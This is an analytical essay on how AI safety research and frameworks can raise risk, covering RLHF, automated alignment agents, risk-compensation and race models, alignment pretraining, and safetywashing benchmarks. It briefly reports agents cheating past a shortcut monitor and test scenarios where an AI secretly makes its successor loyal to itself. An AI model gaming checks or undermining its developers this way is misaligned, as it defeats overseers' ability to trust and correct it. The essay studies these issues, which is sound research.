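Hou and Green's reply concerns readers who mean harm. Even if it were correct about all of them, safety work could still raise risk through people with ordinary motives, such as a company that wants a better product or a government that fears falling behind a rival. The clearest examples come from technical research, which can improve a product directly. Frameworks can also raise risk by making AI look safe enough to use or by describing its development as a race.

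### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as safety research and became commercially valuable. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended the work's overall effect, and critics replied in the comments.

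Christiano argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solutions. More ambitious proposals also need a way to learn from costly human judgments, which most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought was impractical. A working system proved it practical and gave people real failures to study.

The main objection is that RLHF made models more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that imitation, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as its value grew. He added that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were, and that progress would then have come later but more abruptly. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer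 by a few days.

One critic thought the effect was much larger, arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The critic considered ChatGPT's success equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano credited the success mainly to an easy-to-use product and a public that had not noticed how much models had improved.

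Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement once they compared figures. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept an increase of that size, and estimated that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would hasten AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, which would raise the estimate to about three to ten weeks. All of these numbers are guesses, and people who agree on them can still disagree about how much harm a few weeks would do.

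The commenters had little evidence about RLHF itself. OpenAI had released one model trained on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and then a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano judged the improvement modest, but OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as an example of how unusable a product could be without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

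Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. This is fair, but it applies to the harm too, because developing a method earlier brings forward its commercial uses as well as its safety benefits. The dispute is therefore about which of these effects mattered more during the time gained, and neither side measured that.

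Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* offers a more general way to think about such cases. It compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery makes certain later ones easier to reach. Some paths lead to safe superintelligent AI and others to dangerous AI, and the hastiest players will build whichever they reach first. Steiner calls research dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad technologies. Nobody can tell from such a discovery alone whether it will do more good than harm, because that depends on what other researchers do next.

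Alignment research with direct applications will always have commercial uses, because a clever system that doesn't do what its owner wants is useless. Steiner finds this only partly reassuring. A method that makes dangerous AI workable would presumably work for safe AI too, but it can make larger systems profitable before anyone knows how to make them safe. Research on one component of an alignment plan carries a different danger, because other people can use the result and ignore the rest of the plan. For example, a safety researcher may want a system to cope with unusual inputs, and somebody else can use that work to make a system perform well in new domains.

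Christiano expected the accidental contribution of safety researchers to be small because there are so few of them. Steiner agrees that they are few, perhaps 300 people in alignment compared with 300,000 in AI, but thinks the comparison is misleading. A leading machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of the conference's work on that topic. Few of the others were relevant to superintelligent AI, and Steiner guesses that the effective number of competitors is closer to ten. This guess is very rough, but the argument is plausible for research that anticipates future systems. It is much less plausible for a small improvement to an existing product.

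### Automating alignment research

The procedure for safety research can also have other uses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that correct faults in other models. Chen and Kirchner worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team chose ten faults that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

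For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method and wrote a short paper. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on several benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall.

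For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Separately, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

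In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, to 65% in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

Little in this procedure is specific to alignment. It requires a model to train, a numerical score and a program that calculates the score. If somebody replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics, the agents could search for ways to increase capability. A censor could replace the benchmarks with a list of questions that a model must refuse. Because the code is public, another user could also remove the monitor that forbids shortcuts. Chen and colleagues made none of these substitutions, so it is uncertain how well they would work.

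The original setup would also have allowed methods that made a model more capable as well as safer. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, but only to reject methods that made a model significantly worse at them.

The code may add little to what capability researchers would have done anyway. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get, while some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If they are right, companies already had good reason to automate capability research without the code. Automation in general will probably still help capability more than safety, even if this code makes little difference.

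Automation could also produce false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then wrongly believe it had aligned its next system. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing faults for which established tests exist. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those, but acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A developer that wrongly trusts its tests will probably release a system sooner and to more people.

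### Safer systems and wider use

People may respond to a real safety improvement by taking more risk, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have had this effect, because more reliable models could have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, ones. Its author says in a comment that the post was meant to set out the logic, not to show that the effect occurs in any particular field.

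An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. The expected number of accidents is

$$A = pN$$

where $p$ is the chance of an accident each time somebody uses a system and $N$ is the number of uses. Suppose that people use a system 10,000 times a year and that one use in 1,000 causes an accident, which gives 10 accidents. Safety work then halves the accident rate, and people respond by using the system three times as much. The new total is

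$$0.0005 \times 30{,}000 = 15$$

If safety work halves the accident rate per use but triples use, expected accidents rise by half. In general, if safety work multiplies the accident rate by $r$ and use by $g$, it multiplies expected accidents by $rg$, which here is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$.

If a safety improvement halves the accident rate, total accidents fall as long as use less than doubles. Use might not double because nearly everyone who wants the system already has it, a regulator limits its use, or customers care more about price than safety. Larger improvements are harder to cancel out. After a 90% cut in the accident rate, use would have to grow more than tenfold before accidents increased.

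The effect of the safety work also depends on why use grew. If use would have tripled without any safety work, there would have been 30 accidents, and the safety work prevented half of them. The system may also replace something more dangerous. If the 20,000 extra uses replace human work that would have caused two accidents per 1,000 tasks, the change prevents 40 accidents caused by people and adds five caused by AI. But if people start to trust the system with tasks that are more hazardous, the extra accidents could be worse than the old ones.

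In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied how rival states make a related choice, whether to deploy a more powerful technology. In their model, two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, and their knowledge of the technology grows over time. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. Each state's payoff is $-1$ if there is a disaster, $0$ if it wins, and $-e$ if it loses, where $e$ measures the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1.

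A safety improvement makes a disaster less likely if the states don't change what they deploy, but it also makes the most powerful version more tempting. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is low ($e = 0.3$) and one state has a technical lead. If each attempt with the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything until the lagging state catches up or somebody fully masters the technology. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster. A further reduction from 16% would lower it, because neither state would have a riskier option left to adopt.

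According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation weakens or reverses safety gains when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. It is less of a concern between bitter enemies, who may be deploying those technologies anyway. Stafford and colleagues wrote that major powers had held back from deploying fully autonomous weapons because they feared terrible mistakes, and that a partial safety improvement might end this restraint. They suggested that researchers should sometimes either wait to share partial improvements until they can remove most of the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

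The thresholds of 17% and 20% depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and nobody knows whether real governments are near such a point. A governance framework could have a similar effect without improving any technology. For example, a certificate might lead hospitals or armies to trust a system more than its safeguards justify, and so to use it more, even though $p$ had not changed.

### Races and talk of races

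In Stafford and colleagues' model, greater enmity never reduces the risk of disaster. Enmity depends partly on what each side believes about the other, which public language can influence. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. They also considered descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

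It is hard to write about the dangers of competition without calling it a race. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on how an AGI race could affect international stability, predicts that the race between the leading AI powers will probably intensify. An official could read that as a reason to negotiate or to hurry. The effect of the word "race" is also hard to isolate, because the United States and China are rivals whatever researchers call their competition.

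*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how much enmity could matter. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and the team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ again measures enmity. When $\mu$ is low, teams differ little in skill, so cutting safety is an effective way to get ahead.

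Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it now causes a disaster slightly more often, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

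$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this exceeds 1, the team takes every precaution. With two teams and $\mu = 1$, an enmity $e$ of 0.5 gives complete safety. If rhetoric persuaded both teams that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, $e$ would rise to 1 and the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

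| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$e = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **$e = 1$, $\mu = 1$** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **$e = 1$, $\mu = 2$** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' chooses the same level of caution whether it is strong or weak. A team that knows it is weak can realize that it probably won't win without cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, and it takes the greatest risk when a rival is close behind.

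Many governance proposals would require developers to report what their systems can do. Regulators need this information to notice danger, but the table suggests that rivals might respond to it by taking more risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* qualifies this worry with a model in which states may compete less after learning that their capabilities are far apart, or cut safety drastically after learning that they are close. In that model, public information is less dangerous than private information, except when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. Armstrong and colleagues assumed an extreme case of this exception, in which the highest score always wins.

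Whether a measure raises or lowers risk can also depend on how much money and computing power each competitor has. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of a cutoff the industry is on. A framework that restricted computing power could therefore reduce risk in one industry and increase it in another. None of these models estimates enmity or skill from real developers, so a regulator can use them to work out what it needs to find out, but not to predict what a particular disclosure rule would do.

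### AI safety writing as training data

Language models learn from text that includes writing about AI, such as research on deceptive systems and novels about murderous ones. If much of that writing describes AI behaving badly, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might behave the same way. A warning about AI could then contribute to the danger even if no human reader acted on it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the training data. AI systems facing a serious decision chose the harmful action in one model's documents and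 the acceptable action in the other's.

The researchers then put the models through 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions. In one scenario, for example, it could train its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations from 2,671 of these questions and none of the other 1,503. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

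| Training data | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Documents about misaligned AI added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Documents about aligned AI added** | 9% | 6% |

Existing discussion of AI seems to have led the models to make worse choices, but the additional bad examples had only a small effect, which did not extend to situations outside the documents. Good examples had a much larger effect, which also appeared in those situations.

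Some of the difference survived further training for helpfulness and safety. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to correct. But when the researchers added such documents only late in the initial training, the harm could last. Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general capability by two to four percentage points.

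The experiment asked models to choose between two written options, which is weak evidence of what an agent would do over hours of work. The models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. Their filter removed safety research along with general discussion of AI and of hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from safety research.

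A single governance framework probably poses only a tiny direct risk. Tice and colleagues used about 2,800 documents for each side of each situation, whereas a framework is one document among billions of pages. Hou and Green's framework also mostly describes people and institutions, not AI behaviour that a model could imitate. Tice and colleagues concede that somebody could use their method to make a model worse, but reply that simpler ways exist, much as Hou and Green reply about bad actors. Their results also give safety writers little reason to avoid describing danger, since the most helpful documents often showed an AI system considering a harmful action and then rejecting it.

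## How can safety gains be separated from capability gains?

Making a model safer may also make it more capable, so a higher safety score alone does not show how much of the gain came from capability. Chen and colleagues, for example, checked only that their agents' methods did not make a model significantly less capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to check for capability gains too.

One recommended approach is to measure how much a method improves a safety goal, such as resistance to hostile inputs. Researchers also measure how much the method changes something that rises with general capabilities, such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images or the reward an agent earns in Atari video games. They can then claim a safety gain if the method improved safety more than it would have improved by default. More cautious researchers can aim for almost no effect on general capabilities.

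Caution is needed because a more intelligent system may avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause, but it can also do more damage if somebody uses it to cause harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to the difference between intellectual and moral virtues, since a knowledgeable and rigorous agent isn't necessarily honest or kind.

### Models A, B and C

Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety test. Model B scores better than A and has the same general capabilities. Model C also scores better than A, but it is more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B because C's extra capability, a capabilities externality, could help or harm safety. They consider C's overall effect less clear, but don't claim that C is more dangerous than A.

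Hendrycks and Mazeika's real example is anomaly detection for programs that classify photographs. A detector should notice when a photograph belongs to none of the categories the program has learned. Researchers score it by the chance that it rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal image, so guessing scores 50%. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this score against accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that more accurate programs also tended to detect anomalies better. A researcher could therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by training a more accurate classifier. The plot also shows that detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy, and only that kind of improvement makes a program safer than expected for its accuracy.

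Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories about well-behaved AI would pass this test. The model made far fewer misaligned choices even though its general capability fell slightly, so greater capability cannot explain the improvement.

Many other goals mix safety and capability gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) and honesty, and count accuracy as a general capability. They see a similar problem in training on people's preferences, as in RLHF, because people prefer smarter assistants. They suggest modelling lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about how a model performs tasks.

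An earlier forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote applies this thinking to whole areas of research. It considers how much general progress would help each area, and how much work on the area would add to general capabilities:

| Area | Effect of general progress on the area | Effect of the work on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Averseness to power** | Probably harmful | Would reduce them somewhat |
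| **Honesty** | Little evidence that it helps | Small, though lie detection might uncover hidden knowledge |
| **Moral decision-making** | Helpful | Small, if researchers avoid modelling preferences about tasks |
| **Automated moral philosophy** | Helpful | Small, unless the work spreads to research in general |

These are judgments rather than measurements. The post also concedes that a system that avoids power would be worth less commercially, and questions whether any military would want one. A method can therefore improve the safety-capabilities balance in a laboratory but do little good because nobody adopts it.

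### Which technology arrives first

Differential technological development is the strategy of reducing risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. The encyclopedia article *Differential technological development* credits Bostrom with proposing it in 2002 and applying it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) when they write that safety researchers can "differentially" improve safety.

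*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes how governments and research funders could delay or halt technologies that increase risk, or speed up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies include defences, technologies that improve safety, and lower-risk substitutes. The paper's model is climate policy, which advances low-emission technologies ahead of others.

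The order in which dangerous AI capabilities and defences arrive matters. Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive in 2035 and a defence against it in 2038, leaving people exposed for three years. Research that brings both forward by two years still leaves them exposed for three years, starting in 2033. Research that brings only the defence forward by two years cuts the exposure to one year. Work that produces model C resembles the first kind of research, and work that produces model B resembles the second.

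Differential technology development works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The October 2022 version of *Differential technology development* calls the approach a principle and says it may be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely. The revised 2023 abstract describes it more modestly as one lens for generating options, which then need broader consideration.

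The more modest description seems right, because even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. *Differential technological development: some early thinking* used survey results in a simple model and found that faster AI progress could easily reduce the overall risk of the most extreme catastrophes. But the result depended on numbers that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values could reverse it.

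Governance frameworks might fall under the strategy too. In the forum post that introduced their paper, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in a definition of technology that covers "not only gadgets but also methods, techniques and institution design principles". On that definition, a framework that reduces risk should be developed early, but it remains just as hard to decide whether a particular framework reduces risk.

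### Why a ratio misleads

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers improve "so to speak, a safety-capabilities ratio". They evidently mean this loosely, and someone who calculated the ratio literally could mistake ordinary progress for a safety gain.

Suppose that tests score both capability $C$ and safety $S$ out of 100, and that existing models follow the line

$$S = C - 10$$

Suppose a model's expected safety score is its capability score minus 10. If a developer replaces a model that scores 50 on capability and 40 on safety with one that scores 60 and 50, the ratio of safety to capability rises from 0.80 to 0.83, even though the new model is exactly as safe as expected for its capability. The ratio equals $1 - 10/C$, where $C$ is the capability score, so it rises with capability even without any special effort on safety.

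A better measure is the distance from the trend:

$$d = S - f(C)$$

Here $f(C)$ is the safety score that existing models of capability $C$ typically achieve, which in this example is $C - 10$. If $d$ is positive, the model is safer than is typical for its capability.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Ratio | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| **More capable, no special safety work** | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 0 |
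| **Equally capable, with safety work** | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | +5 |
| **More capable, with safety work** | 60 | 53 | 0.88 | +3 |
| **Much more capable, safety neglected** | 70 | 58 | 0.83 | −2 |

The developer of the last model could advertise a better ratio than the original's, even though the model is two points less safe than others of the same capability. The ratio can also fall even when a model stays on the trend. If existing models followed $S = C + 10$ instead, a model on the trend would have a ratio of 1.20 at a capability of 50 but 1.17 at a capability of 60.

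A ratio also needs a meaningful zero, which many scores lack. On some scales, a model of average capability scores zero by definition and a weaker one scores below zero, so dividing by the capability score makes no sense. The distance from the trend line avoids this problem, because moving the zero of the capability scale moves the line with it.

Calculating the distance requires enough comparable models to estimate the line. If ordinary models typically fall four points above or below it, a model three points above it may be there by chance. The line also moves over time. Once every developer uses a good safety method, a new model that uses it shows no advantage, even though the method still protects people.

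The safety scale matters as well. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines of reliability, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 90% to 99% gains nine percentage points and going from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one, but each step divides the number of failures by ten. A distance in percentage points would therefore make work on a nearly reliable system look trivial. Hendrycks and Mazeika think such work is especially valuable for existential risks, because a single failure would be permanent.

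### What the distance leaves out

A model can refuse more harmful requests than the trend for its capability predicts and still be more dangerous than its predecessor. Suppose criminals send 1,000 harmful requests to a model that refuses 90% of them, and each of the 100 successes does one unit of harm. A more capable successor refuses 95%, when the trend predicts only 92%. Only 50 requests succeed, but the better answers do four units of harm each, so total harm doubles from 100 units to 200.

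Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as an interaction between the severity and prevalence of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. A more capable model can increase the hazard, while the safety score measures only how often a safeguard works. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom offers a rule of thumb that addresses total risk, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. By that rule, a company with an excellent safety-capabilities balance may still be wrong to release its next model.

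The distance also does not depend on who controls the system. If a Chinese developer trained its chatbot to refuse more of the political questions on a censor's list, without changing its general capabilities, the chatbot's distance from the trend would increase, just as it would if the questions were about bombs. The calculation uses the safety score as given, so it cannot correct a score that a censor has defined.

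### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how many of the common safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. They suggest it may happen because a company wants to look responsible, an applicant wants money from a funder interested in safety, or people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research.

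They tested 26 chat models, ranging from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. They also tested 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. To measure general capability, they used twelve benchmarks on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, and then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model $i$ is

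$$\text{score}_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled result on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark in the combination. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. For the chat models it ran from −7.56 to 4.85.

Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings match, −100% if one reverses the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. For example, if four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

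The results for chat models varied widely. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model:

| Area | What the benchmarks test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment with preferences** | Whether people or AI judges like the answers | 62% to 79% |
| **Knowledge of ethics** | Recognizing moral considerations | 82% |
| **Ethical behaviour** | Avoiding harm in text games, and not flattering the user | −67% to −50% |
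| **Bias** | Stereotypes and unequal decisions | −37% to 33% |
| **Misconceptions** | Rejecting common false beliefs | 81% |
| **Scalable oversight** | Hard science questions and long texts | 78% to 89% |
| **Calibration** | Expressing the right confidence (two measures) | 20% and 96% |
| **Older hostile inputs** | Coping with misleading or altered text | 46% to 82% |
| **Jailbreaks** | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −43% to −28% |
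| **Weapons knowledge** | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks track general capability. In the table, ten of the 22 measures have correlations above 40% with the capabilities score. The share depends on which benchmarks they chose and how they counted them. For example, three of the 22 are parts of a single test of weapons knowledge. Results were similar when they replaced the capabilities score with an estimate of the computing power used in training.

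Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One of its benchmarks, GPQA, contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers, including Betty Li Hou, who proposed the four-level framework with Green, hoped it would support realistic experiments on such supervision. Ren and colleagues classify GPQA as a capability benchmark because its scores have a 78% correlation with general capabilities. A higher GPQA score is therefore not in itself evidence of better supervision, though the supervision experiments can still be useful.

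A negative correlation means that more capable models scored worse. For example, they were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred, and they contained more information that could help someone make a weapon. A small model can score very well on the weapons test simply because it contains little information.

### Two measures of calibration

Calibration shows how the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. If a model is well calibrated, answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts and consists of two parts:

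$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(1 - a)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence, $a$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The first term is the calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right.

Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of the Brier score is zero for each. The other part is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the weaker model and $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for the stronger one. The stronger model appears better calibrated only because it knows more. Across chat models, Brier results had a 96% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while a measure that uses only the calibration error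 had a 20% correlation. Ren and colleagues recommend that measure for comparing models, although the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

Even the better measure does not always separate safety from capability cleanly. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, its correlation with accuracy was 48%, above Ren and colleagues' threshold for a low correlation. Their conclusion about TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions, also depends on how answers are scored. Chat models' multiple-choice results had an 81% correlation with capability. The correlation fell to 33% when the models wrote their own answers and a judge assessed only whether the answers were true, but rose to 73% when the score also required them to be informative.

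The sample is fairly small, and eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so they are not independent evidence. Even with 26 independent models, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 20% in either direction. The clearest results, such as those above 75%, are unlikely to be flukes, but the difference between a correlation of 35% and one of 45% means little.

Ren and colleagues also argue in *Safetywashing* that verbal reasoning predicts these correlations poorly, and they support this by listing plausible arguments on both sides of several debates. Yet the predictions in the forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote held up fairly well. The post predicted that general progress would help moral decision-making and worsen power-seeking. In the later measurements, knowledge of ethics rose strongly with capability, and more capable models tended to seek more power in the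 text games. Two successes don't prove much, especially since Hendrycks also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, but they suggest that reasoning about an area before measuring it has some value.

### When a correlated measure still matters

The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability across many models does not show whether a particular method improved safety. Anomaly detection, which Hendrycks and Mazeika use to illustrate real safety progress, also correlates with accuracy. A method makes progress when it scores above the trend for its accuracy, which researchers can measure on a correlated benchmark as long as they also report capability.

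Ren and colleagues reply that such rules of use tend not to last. Early research on whether image classifiers could cope with corrupted pictures used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work drifted towards measures that did not. Similarly, a test for bias included some questions with clear answers only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as evidence of safety, although those results have a 77% correlation with capability. These cases are a good reason to prefer a benchmark that excludes capability by design where one exists, but a weaker reason to abandon a correlated benchmark that has no substitute.

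A property that improves with capability can also matter for safety. A patient who gets a correct answer about a drug is safer, whether the model learned it through safety research or ordinary training. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties can be desirable, but they advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow, because ordinary progress will probably solve the others. That advice assumes progress will be fast enough, and a hospital that needs 99.9% reliability this year gains little from a trend that may reach that level later.

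A correlation also does not prove that capability caused the improvement. Companies that can afford to train highly capable models may also spend more on safety training. The base models, which have not had that training, help to check this. Their results on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA still had a 70% correlation with capability, so greater spending on safety is unlikely to explain most of the pattern on that benchmark.

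Another objection is that some safety problems appear only in capable models, so researchers have to build such models to study them. Christiano gave a related defence of RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems do not require new capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply stronger models. They also doubt that a well-intentioned group could reliably race ahead and keep its lead. Their answer works for a university team but is less useful to a company that builds the leading models, because waiting for someone else's stronger models would mean it had already decided to slow down.

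*Project Proposal* called for a thorough study of this trade-off, because its author knew of no such study. It also raised the concern that researchers might accept convenient arguments so that they could continue their work. Reporting both measurements would make such arguments harder to accept, but someone would still have to decide how much extra capability a given safety gain justifies.

A low correlation with capability does not guarantee that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have almost no correlation with capability. A benchmark that every model passes is equally uninformative. For example, most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs.

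A safety benchmark's independence from capability may also disappear as models improve. ANLI, a test of reasoning about text, collected examples that fooled the best language models of the time, and ImageNet-A collected natural photographs that were difficult for image classifiers. Ren and colleagues suggest that both may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 their correlations with it had reached 82% and 98%. They advise developers to recheck safety benchmarks regularly as training methods change. Their own figures also need rechecking, since they come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

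## How should a framework without a benchmark be judged and published?

Researchers who change a model can measure how much safer it is than the trend for its capability predicts, but Hou and Green changed no model, so they can't make that measurement. A reader judging the framework has to start from Hou and Green's own account of its risks, though researchers are rarely impartial about their own work.

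### Two completed X-risk sheets

For comparison, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) also includes a completed X-risk sheet, for a technical method. The method looks for patterns in a language model's internal activity that match concepts such as honesty or harm, and uses them to monitor the model or nudge its behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who designed the sheet, are co-authors of the paper, so the answers are presumably close to what they had in mind when they wrote the questions.

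Under item 9, Zou and colleagues say their work improves safety more than general capabilities because the method mainly improves transparency and control, and nudges a model that otherwise stays fixed. Readers can check this claim. The method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points, and Ren and colleagues later found that multiple-choice scores on that test tend to rise with capability. Since the underlying model stayed the same, the gain probably came from drawing out knowledge it already had. A sceptic could call that a capability gain too, and could run other tests to find out. Hou and Green's answer under item 9 contains no claim that readers could test this way.

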